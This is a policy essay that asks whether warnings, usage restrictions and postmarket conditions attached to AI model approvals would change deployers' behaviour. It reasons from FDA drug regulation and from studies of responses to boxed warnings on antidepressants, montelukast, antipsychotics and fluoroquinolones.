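# Whether caveated approvals of AI models change how deployers behave

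## What a caveated approval is and how it could change a deployer's choices

A caveated approval is permission to release a product that comes with a warning, a restriction on use, or a duty to supply later evidence. Drug regulators routinely grant such approvals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can approve a useful but dangerous drug with a prominent warning on its label. It can also require pharmacies to confirm a blood test before dispensing the drug, or require the maker to run another trial after sales begin. Several research groups and think tanks want governments to vet the most capable AI models in a similar way. A vetting body that finds a model neither clearly safe nor clearly unacceptable would probably attach similar conditions.

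Such conditions work only if they change what someone else does. A drug warning, for example, protects people only if a doctor or patient acts differently because of it. With an AI model, the one who must act differently is often the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses the model in its own work or service, such as a hospital, an employer or a law firm. Regulators usually have the most power over the developer, the company that makes and releases the model, but they often want to change what the deployer does.

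### Whom each caveat binds

The developer must publish a warning, but deployers and end users are free to ignore it. Courts may later hold that against them. Under the American "learned intermediary" rule, a drug maker fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber rather than the patient. But a lawsuit would come after the choice to ignore the warning and wouldn't prevent it.

Restrictions on use or access can apply to anyone in the supply chain. A regulator might allow a developer to supply only certain customers, require deployers to train their staff, or require end users to enrol in a registry. The effect depends heavily on whether the supplier withholds the product until somebody has checked that the condition is met.

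A requirement to produce more evidence after approval applies only to the developer. Deployers carry on as before while the study runs, and are affected only if the results lead the regulator to change the label or withdraw the product.

### How the FDA approves a drug and attaches conditions

The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* describes how the agency approves drugs. A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in a series of human trials. It sends the results to the FDA with a proposed label. The agency's physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the file but usually do not test the drug themselves. They generally expect two well-designed clinical trials, in case the first result came from chance or bias, though one convincing trial can be enough for a rare disease. The FDA approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its known and potential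 risks for the intended patients. A risk that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal illness with no other treatment.

Approval therefore depends on weighing benefits against risks, and caveats can shift that balance. According to the FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), the warnings section of an ordinary drug label should be based on reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, not definitive proof. Under the same guidance, companies should avoid phrases such as "use with caution" and name a concrete step, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring.

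The boxed warning ranks above this and is the most prominent safety warning the FDA places on a drug label. According to *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a textbook chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the box appears at the start of the prescribing information and is used especially for risks that may lead to death or serious injury. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA most often requires one after a drug is on sale, when reports from practice suggest a plausible link to harm. Doctors can still prescribe a drug that carries the warning. Klasmeier (2023) notes in *FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use* that the agency generally does not directly regulate prescribing decisions, and that doctors commonly prescribe drugs for conditions or patients outside the approved label.

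When a drug's label is not enough, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety program that the maker must design, run and periodically assess. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about REMS*, the agency would refuse or withdraw the drug without the program. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an account of the FDA's perspective for physicians, counted about 75 programs in late 2014. Of these, 36 only provided information, through letters, websites and fact sheets. The other 39 added steps such as certifying the prescriber or monitoring the patient.

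The FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* explains that before dispensing certain drugs, a pharmacist must verify that the prescriber has enrolled or that the patient has had the required laboratory test. The pharmacist may check by phone, on a website, or through the pharmacy's own software. Patients may have to wait for the drug until the paperwork is complete. The FDA acknowledges that these requirements burden doctors and can delay treatment, and it can require the manufacturer to modify a program to reduce the burden.

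One attraction for the FDA is flexibility. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* quotes a description of REMS as having moved the agency's decisions from a binary choice, on or off the market, toward "more tiered, nuanced controls." The FDA also reports that it has never removed a drug from the market because its REMS failed to contain a serious risk. That record is equally consistent with programs that work and with an agency that finds it easier to adjust a program than to pull a drug.

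An approval can also come with studies to be done later. The FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* distinguishes postmarket requirements, which a statute or regulation compels, from postmarket commitments, which the maker has agreed to but is not legally required to make. Requirements include confirmatory trials for drugs given accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Since 2008 the FDA has also been able to require studies of serious safety risks. Makers must report progress to the FDA every year, and the agency publishes each study's status, such as ongoing, delayed or fulfilled.

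Drug makers can take years to complete the studies they commit to when the FDA approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments and submitted another 8 for review. Some of the other 51 may not yet have been due, so the makers had not necessarily broken their commitments. But doctors had still prescribed the drugs for years without much of the evidence the agency had asked for.

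### Why some want this for AI

Carpenter and Ezell, who work at Harvard, give the clearest account of what an "FDA for AI" would be. They define approval regulation as requiring a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and letting the regulator use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. Firms test more because the regulator's bar for launch is likely to be higher than their own. And a firm that will need approval for its next product has reason to behave well with its current one. Carpenter and Ezell analyse this arrangement for AI but don't advocate it.

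*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system based mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission to begin a training run above some large computation threshold. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements and the experiments to test each one. A model that passed would get a deployment card setting out the legal conditions of its use, which is effectively a caveated approval.

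The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes a similar argument by comparing AI models with medical devices. The British research institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, and more novel. It recommended an approval gate for the model itself and, in critical or high-risk areas, another for each application. Deployers would also have to document planned and foreseeable modifications, disclose incidents including near misses, and restrict or retire a model that proves harmful.

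The most recent of these proposals is *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published in August by the Washington think tank Third Way. It argues that voluntary vetting cannot last because developers can withdraw at any time. (The US government does judge whether models have advanced cyber capabilities, under Executive Order 14409.) Sexton wants a mandatory decision on whether a model is safe to release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and every decision could be reversed. The reviewer could be the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose $15 million budget Sexton would raise to at least $100 million, or private auditors licensed by the government. A government office may be slow and open to White House interference, while auditors paid by the developers they audit may approve models without real scrutiny.

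The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which takes no position on creating a new agency, argues that FDA-style tools suit particular applications better than the underlying model, because people can test whether an application does its job but can't list all of a model's uses in advance. The report also notes that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market. If that holds for AI, a regulator that approves now and attaches duties for later gives up much of its leverage before those duties are due.

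### Objections in principle, and the problem of fit

Early opposition came largely from libertarian writers. It revived when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe," "just like an FDA drug." The White House chief of staff partly retracted this. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that delaying approval also causes deaths. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it was available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from this and related delays. It argues that regulators err toward delay because the public blames them for side effects but not for the deaths of people waiting for treatment.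 It adds that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months and have countless harmless uses, that large firms survive paperwork better than startups do, and that licensing a tool that produces speech looks like unconstitutional prior restraint.

The two sides nearly agree on the point about incumbents, since the Ada Lovelace Institute lists it among the limits of its own model. The argument from delay is strong against a slow veto but incomplete, because the essay counts the people who died waiting and not those whom a refusal saved. *Certified Safe* gives an example of the kind of harm a refusal can prevent. In 1937 more than 100 people died from a liquid medicine that its maker had checked for flavor, appearance and fragrance but never for toxicity. The argument is also weaker against caveats than against outright refusal, since a caveated approval is one way to release something early, though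 this only helps if the caveat has some effect.

Carpenter and Ezell raise a different difficulty, that the approval process used for drugs may not suit AI models. A regulator can identify a drug by its molecule, but an AI model has no such clear boundary. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can change what a model does, as can the software a deployer builds around it, and nobody has settled how much change makes a new product that needs a new approval. This also makes evidence harder to combine. A regulator can pool data from thousands of patients who took the same pill, but may learn little about one version of a model from incidents involving another that was modified differently.

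The harms are also deeply uncertain. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they can measure it and estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell apply the economist Frank Knight's notion of uncertainty to frontier AI, meaning that one can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. They add that some of the harms may not be on anyone's list. Testers who attack a model to find its flaws tend to look for failures they can already imagine. Similarly, the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this proves approval regulation impossible, and testing methods have had two years to improve since they wrote.

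A useful caveat names a hazard and a step that reduces it. A regulator who can't name the hazard will be tempted to write that the model may make mistakes and that users should use judgment. That is close to "use with caution", a phrase the FDA tells drug companies to leave out.

### A deployer is not quite a prescriber

Deployers differ from doctors who prescribe approved drugs. A doctor is a licensed individual, whereas a deployer may be a firm in which one manager buys the model, another pays for the safeguards, and the staff who use it never see the warning. Carpenter and Ezell point out that professional standards and the courts constrain how doctors use approved drugs, and that comparable institutions for AI are at an early stage. Deployers also tend to have less expertise than developers and can't see much of the developer's information about the model.

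Unlike a doctor, who can't reformulate a pill, a deployer can also fine-tune a model or connect it to other software, and so may use it outside the conditions the regulator tested. The AI Now Institute contrasts a drug, "a fixed object," with AI systems that developers update often. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it without telling anyone, leaving the deployer to follow a caveat written for a version it no longer uses.

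One advantage of hosting for a regulator is that a developer that controls access can refuse a customer, much as a pharmacist can. The developer largely loses that option once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

### A simple rule for when a deployer complies

The following rule is an explanatory aid, and real organisations are messier. A deployer complies with a caveat when

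*c* < (Δ*p* × *L*) + (*q* × *F*)

Here *c* is the cost of complying, Δ*p* is how much the deployer believes complying would reduce the chance of harm, and *L* is the loss the deployer itself would bear if the harm occurred. The chance of being caught is *q*, and the penalty is *F*.

Suppose a caveat calls for staff to review a model's outputs, which would cost the deployer $50,000, and a serious error would cost it $1 million. The deployer believes review would lower the chance of such an error by 1 percentage point. That makes review worth $10,000, so the deployer skips it. The regulator then publishes a warning that convinces the deployer the reduction would be 3 points. Review is now worth $30,000, which is still too little. If there is also a 10% chance of a $300,000 penalty for skipping review, avoiding it is worth another $30,000, and the deployer complies because the total of $60,000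 exceeds the cost.

Informing a deployer can change its choices by changing Δ*p*. In the example, the warning tripled the deployer's estimate but didn't change its behavior. Without a penalty, the estimate would have had to exceed 5 points to do that. A warning that repeats what deployers already believe doesn't change Δ*p*.

Shifting liability to the deployer raises *L*. Suppose that before the warning the developer would have borne $800,000 of the loss and the deployer $200,000, and that the warning moves the whole million onto the deployer. If review lowers the chance of error by 3 percentage points, its value to the deployer rises from $6,000 to $30,000. If review costs $50,000, the deployer still won't do it. The caveat then only moves the blame, because the error is as likely as before and the developer has $800,000 less at stake and less reason to fix the model. Had review cost $20,000,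 the same shift would have led the deployer to review. Insurance has the opposite effect. If a policy covers half the deployer's loss, the $60,000 total in the example with the penalty falls to $45,000, and the deployer stops complying.

Enforcement affects *q*, the chance of being caught, and *F*, the penalty. At 3 points and a $300,000 penalty, *q* must exceed about 1 in 15. Under a law with a large fine but no inspectors, *q* may never get that high.

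A gate stops the deployer from using the model without complying, so the deployer compares *c* with what the model is worth to it. If the model brings in $200,000, the deployer pays the $50,000; if it brings in $40,000, the deployer gives it up or switches to a rival without the caveat, which is substitution. A gate therefore doesn't depend on the deployer believing the warning, but it does need a supplier able to refuse and a check that is hard to fake. If ticking a box opens the gate, the deployer can pass it without spending the $50,000.

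The rule counts only the deployer's own loss, so it leaves out harm to patients or job applicants who never sue. It also treats the deployer as a single rational decision-maker and does not account for spillover, where a warning changes behavior among people or for uses it did not target.

### How researchers measure the effect of a warning

Regulators rarely assign warnings at random, so researchers often use an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a dated event. The usual regression is

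Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the outcome in month t, such as the number of prescriptions, and t₀ is the month of the warning. Dₜ is 0 before the warning and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly trend before the warning. β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at the warning, β₃ is the change in trend afterwards, and εₜ is the variation the model doesn't explain.

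An invented drug has β₀ = 1,000 and β₁ = 10, so its prescriptions grow by 10 a month. A warning arrives in month 25, with β₂ = −150 and β₃ = −15. By month 36 the old trend would have reached 1,360 prescriptions, but the fitted figure is 1,045, which is 315 fewer. Comparing averages would miss most of this drop because of the earlier growth. The mean falls only from 1,125 in the first 24 months to 1,072.5 in the next 12.

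The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the warning. It can't rule out that another event at about the same time caused the change, such as a news scandal, a cheaper competitor or a change in what insurers pay for. It also can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the publicity around it. If doctors heard of the risk early and began to change before the official date, the estimate will usually be too small. Changes in who gets diagnosed, or in how clinics record a diagnosis, can be mistaken for effects of the warning. Neighbouring months also tend to have similar values, which makes results look more certain than they are unless the analyst corrects for it. A comparison series that the warning should not have affected helps with several of these problems, provided the warning didn't affect it indirectly.

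The choice of outcome matters as much as the statistics. A fall in prescriptions shows that doctors changed what they did, but not whether patients ended up better off or simply moved to another risky drug. An AI model that is on the market for 10 to 15 months also yields few monthly observations before or after a warning, and an unannounced update in the middle of the series would look just like a change in the deployer's behavior.

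## Boxed warnings on antidepressants and montelukast

In October 2004 the FDA ordered antidepressants to carry a boxed warning that the drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. The agency wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely. Insurance records list visits, diagnoses and prescriptions, so researchers could later check whether doctors did.

The boxed warning on antidepressants was the last of five FDA statements in 16 months, according to *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, a 2010 study of privately insured American children. In June 2003 the agency recommended against giving one drug, paroxetine (Paxil), to depressed patients under 18. That October it extended its concern to other antidepressants, noted that only fluoxetine (Prozac) had proved effective in depressed children, and called for "close supervision" of high-risk patients at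 the start of treatment. In March 2004 it told the makers of ten antidepressants to add a warning to their labels. In September its advisers saw a pooled analysis of trials of SSRIs, the class that includes Paxil and Prozac. Children on these drugs had suicidal thoughts or attempts at twice the rate of children on a placebo. The advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, and a month later the FDA ordered one for 36 drugs.

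The request for monitoring also became more specific. The October 2004 advisory said that doctors should ideally see the patient or family every week for the first four weeks. A 2005 leaflet for families suggested four visits in the first month, two in the second and one at the end of the third. The FDA could not make doctors follow this schedule, and patients and their insurers would have had to pay for the extra visits.

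### What doctors changed

Doctors quickly changed which drug they prescribed. Among newly diagnosed children who received an antidepressant, the share on paroxetine fell from 20% to 8% after the June 2003 statement, according to *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*. Fluoxetine's share rose more slowly, from 13% before the October 2003 advisory to 28% in the last period studied, which ended in late 2005. The evidence for fluoxetine was not new, so the FDA's endorsement itself seems to have mattered. The proportion of depressed children who received any antidepressant fell from a peak of 26% to 21%, so some doctors had stopped prescribing antidepressants instead of switching to the safer one.

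Libby, Brent and colleagues (2007), in *Decline in Treatment of Pediatric Depression After FDA Advisory*, report a much larger effect, with SSRI prescriptions for children 58% below the level that the earlier trend predicted. The two figures differ partly because the 58% is measured against a projected trend, while the 19% compares two observed rates. Diagnoses of childhood depression rose from 3 to 5 per 1,000 between 1999 and 2004, then fell back to the 1999 rate after the advisory. The team found no significant increase in other treatments to offset the drop in prescriptions.

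Monitoring did not increase, though the FDA had asked for it throughout. Morrato, Orton and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Provider Contact After FDA Advisory on Risk of Pediatric Suicidality*, followed 27,370 children and 193,151 adults who started antidepressants between 1998 and 2005. Before the October 2003 advisory, fewer than 5% made the seven visits the FDA later recommended, and the rate did not change afterwards. The share of children who met a looser standard of three contacts in twelve weeks also stayed the same, at about 60%. Psychiatrists met the looser standard more often than family doctors but met the FDA's no more often. The data end in March 2005, when the seven-visit schedule had only just come out, so they mainly show that the general call for close supervision failed. But *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, with data to late 2005, also found no significant rise in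 the share of children with at least two visits in their first month on a drug.

This is roughly what the compliance rule in the previous section would predict. A doctor could write "fluoxetine" instead of "paroxetine" with no extra effort, but seven visits were a heavy burden, child psychiatrists were scarce, and nobody checked whether the visits took place. Morrato and colleagues add that the FDA had offered no evidence that so many visits would protect patients.

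They also suggest that practices may have feared lawsuits if their care fell short of the FDA's recommendations, and responded by diagnosing and treating less depression. The claims data can't confirm this conjecture, though it fits the pattern. A doctor who worries about liability for an unmonitored patient can either monitor the patient or not treat, and not treating is easier. If the conjecture is right, the warning changed behavior by shifting blame to doctors, but in a way the FDA did not intend.

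The warnings also seem to have affected adults. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* cites a 33% fall in adult SSRI use after the October 2003 advisory on children. Researchers usually call this spillover, but some of it may have been a response to the FDA's March 2004 advice, which also covered monitoring adults.

It is hard to say how much of this the box itself caused. The decline in prescribing began before October 2004, and the FDA's earlier statements had drawn heavy publicity. The changes also may not have lasted. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that SSRI use in the Netherlands and the UK dipped around periods of intense coverage, mostly among the young, but doubled over the decade to 2010.

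### Did the warning raise suicides?

The most serious charge against the antidepressant warning is that it led to more deaths by leaving depressed young people untreated. The main evidence is *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, a 2024 systematic review in *Health Affairs* by Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues. They found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Several of these showed significant falls in mental health care. Suicide deaths and psychiatric drug poisonings, a proxy for suicide attempts, then increased markedly. Only one of the 11 studies measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidal thoughts, and it found no increase in monitoring. Because this was a single study, the reviewers urged caution in drawing conclusions about monitoring, according to HMP Global Learning Network,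 a medical news publisher. Soumerai nevertheless called the overall evidence of net harm "overwhelming."

The causal chain Soumerai and colleagues propose is plausible. They write that the warnings may have frightened both physicians and young people, as Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024) reports. *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (2019), by Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues, describes two Italian patients in their twenties who refused an antidepressant that a psychiatrist had prescribed, partly because of what they had read about the risk, and who later attempted suicide. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and Fornaro's team concede that a rise in suicides alongside a fall in prescribing would not prove a connection.

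The dispute centers on that concession. Most of the evidence that the warning caused deaths is "ecological," meaning it compares rates across whole populations. It can show that prescriptions fell and suicides rose in the same years, but not that the people who died had gone without treatment. Something else that changed for young people in those years could explain the rise, and even the stronger time-series designs can't rule that out.

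Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the boxed warning because it is based on placebo-controlled trials, while the claims that the warning causes harm are not. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, say that opponents of the warning cited several ecological studies misleadingly. The trials establish more than the population data can, but they concern suicidal thoughts and behavior in people taking the drug, and don't settle whether a public warning about that risk does more good than harm.

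Long-run trends are even weaker evidence. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reports that the suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 has tripled since 2001–2005. It is hard to attribute a rise over two decades to a single label change, particularly if prescribing recovered in the US as it did in Europe. Studies that follow individual patients are more useful. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, read them as showing that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. That should reassure anyone who took the boxed warning to mean that the drugs cause deaths. But it doesn't support the argument that the warning killed young people, which would be true only if the drugs lowered their risk rather than leaving it unchanged.

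There is therefore fairly strong evidence that young people received less care and no more monitoring, but only suggestive evidence that more of them died as a result. Regulators still use such warnings. In October 2026 the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, announced new measures to tell all patients on antidepressants about the risk of suicidal thoughts (*Antidepressants*, 2026).

### Montelukast: new patients and existing ones

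Montelukast is a pill for asthma and hay fever, on sale in the US since 1998. After years of reports of depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts, the FDA announced a boxed warning in March 2020. The agency advised doctors to decide case by case whether to use the drug for asthma, and to prescribe it for hay fever only when other treatments had failed. The evidence of harm was mixed, and several studies had found no link.

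Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, measured the response with an interrupted time series. They used private insurance claims to build a new group of asthma patients for each month from October 2017 to December 2022. The months they describe in detail each had roughly 600,000 to 750,000 patients. New use was the number of patients who started montelukast that month, among those who had taken neither it nor a similar drug in the past year. Total use was the share of all the asthma patients who had a current supply.

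New use fell at once. The baseline was 5.8 new users per 1,000 eligible patients a month, and the warning was followed by a drop of 1.7:

1.7 / 5.8 = 0.293, or about 29%.

Allowing for the statistical uncertainty in the drop, the range is about 22% to 38%. New use then stayed at the lower level until the end of the study.

Total use showed no immediate drop. It began to decline slowly, from a baseline of 160.0 per 1,000 to 151.7 by December 2022:

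(160.0 − 151.7) / 160.0 = 0.052, or about 5%.

Even this 5% decline may overstate how many existing patients stopped, because total use includes newcomers and part of the decline came from patients who never started. But the 5% is measured from the start of the series, not against the earlier trend. Before the warning, total use was rising by about 0.2 per 1,000 a month. If that rise had continued for the 62 months from October 2017, total use would have reached 172.4 per 1,000, and the actual figure is 12% below that. The 12% is less reliable than the 5%, though, because the earlier rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

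Shanmugam and colleagues give several possible reasons for the gap between new and existing patients. Some patients and doctors may not have heard of the warning. Others may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug for years without trouble was at little risk. Doctors also often use montelukast when other treatments have not worked well enough, which leaves few alternatives. Years without trouble are a sensible reason to continue, and new patients have no such experience to consider. A low rate of stopping therefore doesn't prove that people ignored the warning.

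The warning's effect is hard to isolate because COVID-19 closed clinics across the US in the same month, and patients who can't see a doctor are unlikely to start a new drug. To account for this, the researchers compared montelukast with nine other non-inhaled asthma drugs that carried no new warning. Use of these drugs continued to grow after March 2020. Relative to them, montelukast's monthly trend fell by 0.9 per 1,000, the same as in the main analysis. The result held when the researchers dropped two comparison drugs that work much like montelukast, since doctors might have become wary of those too. It also held when they left out March and April 2020.

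This makes the pandemic an unlikely explanation for the slow decline in total use, but it is weaker evidence about the 29% drop in new use. The comparison group consisted largely of newer biologic drugs for severe asthma, whose use was already growing and whose patients had strong reasons to stay in treatment. The reported result also concerns total use, whereas closed clinics would mainly have reduced new prescriptions. New use had still not recovered by the end of 2022, after clinics had reopened, which is a better argument that the pandemic did not cause the 29% drop.

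The decline appeared in every age group and at every level of severity, but it was more abrupt among children, whose cases had received most of the press coverage. Shanmugam and colleagues conclude that the FDA may find it hard to target a warning to particular patients. They did not measure whether patients' moods improved or their asthma worsened.

### How typical are these two cases?

Studies of single warnings tend to concern famous ones, but a review by Dusetzina and colleagues covered a broader range. They screened 1,432 articles published from 1990 to 2010 and kept 49, a third of them about antidepressants, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communicating health risk is a risky task for FDA*. Their findings match the two cases above quite well. Advice to monitor patients more closely generally reduced use of the drug but increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. After the FDA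 advised doctors to check patients on antipsychotics for diabetes, for example, glucose testing did not change, according to RT Magazine's *FDA messages not always received*. New use usually fell more than existing use. Advice against a drug for one group of patients often cut use sharply in that group and modestly in groups not at risk, according to the US government summary *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*.

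In *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) selected safety advisories from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US by fixed criteria and analysed the prescription data themselves, because published studies may favor warnings that had an effect. They compared each drug's prescriptions with those in a country that issued no such advisory at the time or with those from an earlier period. Across 20 advisories that did not concern the dose, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.83% over the following 11 months (95% confidence interval 0.73% to 10.93%). The changes varied widely between drugs. Before adjustment for the controls, prescriptions of the diabetes drug pioglitazone fell by 29.2% after a warning about bladder cancer, while those of methylphenidate, used for attention deficit disorder, rose by 5.5%.

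Another four advisories did concern the dose. In one, the FDA recommended lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem. Doctors moved to weaker tablets but supplied more of them, and the total amount dispensed rose by almost 18% relative to the control.

*Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2019) pooled 40 studies of 25 British risk communications and found much larger effects. Targeted prescribing fell by 34% when the regulator restricted or changed a drug's approved uses, by 11% when it only told doctors to "be aware" of a risk, and by 78% when the product was withdrawn. Seven of the studies also measured health outcomes. On average, the harm the regulator wanted to prevent fell by 10%, while unintended harms rose by 7%. These two percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a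 net benefit.

The 34% and the 11% suggest that a regulator should tell doctors exactly what to do, but Morrow and colleagues tested something similar and found no statistically significant advantage. Prescriptions fell by 11.13% after the five advisories with explicit advice relevant to an immediate prescribing decision, and by 4.04% after the other 15 (p = 0.12 for the difference).

These results conflict less than they appear to. To begin with, Morrow's test was weak. The published confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 3.2 and 3.3 points for the two averages. The difference is 7.1 points, and its standard error is

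√(3.2² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of explicit advice therefore runs from about −2 to +16 points. The data are compatible with no benefit, but also with one only somewhat smaller than the 23-point gap that Weatherburn's team found.

The two teams also compared different things. Morrow's study counted even a recommendation to consider the risk when prescribing as "explicit advice", while Weatherburn's category consisted of changes to what the drug was approved for. Only one advisory in Morrow's sample made a major change of that kind. It placed a limit on the antifungal drug ketoconazole, and prescriptions of the drug fell by 26% before adjustment. One case is weak evidence, but that fall is closer to Weatherburn's 34% than to Morrow's average.

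Selection accounts for more of the gap. Many of the studies in Weatherburn's review covered only four drug classes, and researchers may be more likely to publish a study when a warning appears to have worked. Morrow's team left out advisories that covered a whole class of drugs or came within six months of another intervention. Those rules make the estimate cleaner but exclude episodes like the antidepressant one, which involved five statements and constant publicity. So about 6% is a reasonable guess for the effect of an ordinary, isolated warning, and the larger figures apply to restrictions and sustained campaigns.

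### Wording, delivery and who receives the warning

British regulators warned twice, in different ways, about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia, which makes Scotland a natural comparison. Doctors often prescribe these drugs to calm agitation, although the drugs raise the risk of stroke and death. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) tracked prescribing in 87 Scottish general practices from 2001 to 2011.

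| | March 2004 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Letter to all healthcare professionals, marked urgent | Bulletin with limited circulation |
| Advice | Do not use two named drugs for behavioral symptoms; review patients already on such drugs | Weigh the risks and benefits for each patient |
| Immediate change in share of dementia patients on an antipsychotic | −5.9 percentage points | None |
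| Trend per quarter | From +0.61 points to +0.07 | From +0.07 points to −0.44 |
| Patients starting | Brief drop | Gradual decline |
| Patients stopping | Brief rise | No significant change |

The bottom two rows bear on the montelukast puzzle. Existing patients stopped taking the drugs in 2004, when the regulator told doctors to review those patients, but not in 2009, when it gave no such instruction. The gap between new and existing use may depend partly on what regulators ask for. A doctor who reads a general caution will probably remember it when writing the next new prescription, but someone has to search the records to apply it to existing patients.

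In 2004, doctors partly replaced the two named drugs with haloperidol, an older antipsychotic, and for a while prescribed more sleeping pills, tranquilizers and antidepressants. The total still fell roughly a quarter below the old trend.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the delivery, since both changed together. Weatherburn's review can't isolate the effect of delivery either. Prescribing fell 47% after letters sent directly to professionals and 13% after bulletins, but regulators presumably send letters about the most alarming risks, though not consistently. Guthrie and colleagues point out that the 2009 warning concerned an estimated 1,800 deaths a year in the UK, yet appeared only in the bulletin. In the same quarter, the regulator sent letters about seven other drugs, none of which was doing harm on that scale.

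What happens after a warning also affects prescribing. The 2009 warning applied across the UK, but in England the health department also committed to cutting antipsychotic prescriptions for dementia patients by two-thirds. The share of English dementia patients on an antipsychotic fell from 17.0% in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011, while the Scottish share fell from 16.9% to 13.5%. The true difference is probably smaller, because English doctors more than doubled the number of patients they recorded as having dementia, and the extra patients may have had milder illness.

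It is harder to tell whether some kinds of organisation respond better than others. *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings* (Sankar, Swanson and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million visits by Medicare patients with sinus infections, bronchitis or simple urinary infections. Fluoroquinolones are powerful antibiotics that can cause lasting nerve damage, and safer drugs usually work for these conditions. The FDA highlighted the nerve damage in 2013 and advised restricting the drugs' use for all three conditions in 2016.

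After the 2013 warning, prescribing was 3.42 percentage points higher than the earlier trend implied, but this doesn't show that the warning encouraged prescribing. The rate had been falling by 0.18 points a month and averaged only 8.7% over the whole study. At that pace it would have fallen from the average to zero in about four years, so extending the trend in a straight line was bound to exaggerate the later decline. After the 2016 advice, prescribing dropped by 0.77 points, about a tenth of the 7.4% average between the warnings. The restriction appeared to reduce prescribing more than the bare statement of risk did, which is consistent with Weatherburn's finding, but there was no comparison group, and hospitals were running their own campaigns against overuse of antibiotics.

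The differences between organisations were small and inconsistent. Doctors affiliated with teaching hospitals, or with hospitals that treat the most complex cases, cut back more than others after 2013 but not after 2016. Primary care doctors cut back by 1.34 points more than specialists in 2016, but their trend then worsened by 0.06 points a month relative to specialists, enough to cancel the gain in about 22 months. Doctors affiliated with for-profit hospitals did not respond clearly differently from others. This is weak evidence that profit doesn't matter, because the patients were outpatients and the doctor needed only some tie to such a hospital. The anemia drug warning allows a better test because it reached both dialysis clinics and cancer clinics.

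### A warning on a model already in use

The drug evidence suggests that if a regulator put a warning on an AI model, companies that had already built the model into a product would probably keep using it, and the warning would mainly affect companies still choosing a model. Existing deployers would also have reasons to keep the model, since they could weigh their own experience with it against the warning, and replacing it would mean rebuilding and retesting the product.

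An invented example shows how slowly a change in new use affects the total. Let 1,000 services run on the model, with 5% of them dropping it each month and 50 new ones adopting it, so that the number is stable. A warning then cuts adoption by 30%, to 35 a month, and changes nothing else. After *m* months the number of services is

N = 700 + 300 × 0.95ᵐ.

After a year, 862 services still use the model, only 14% fewer than at the start. If just 2% leave each month and 20 new ones would normally replace them, the same 30% cut in new services lowers the total by about 6% in a year. A model that stays on the market for 10 to 15 months could be gone before the warning much reduced the number of services exposed to the hazard.

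Short model lifetimes may also help. When the developer retires a model, every deployer must choose a replacement, so each is again something like a new patient. A caveat in force then might have an effect closer to montelukast's 29% than to its 5%, provided the deployer reconsiders its options rather than simply accepting the developer's suggested upgrade.

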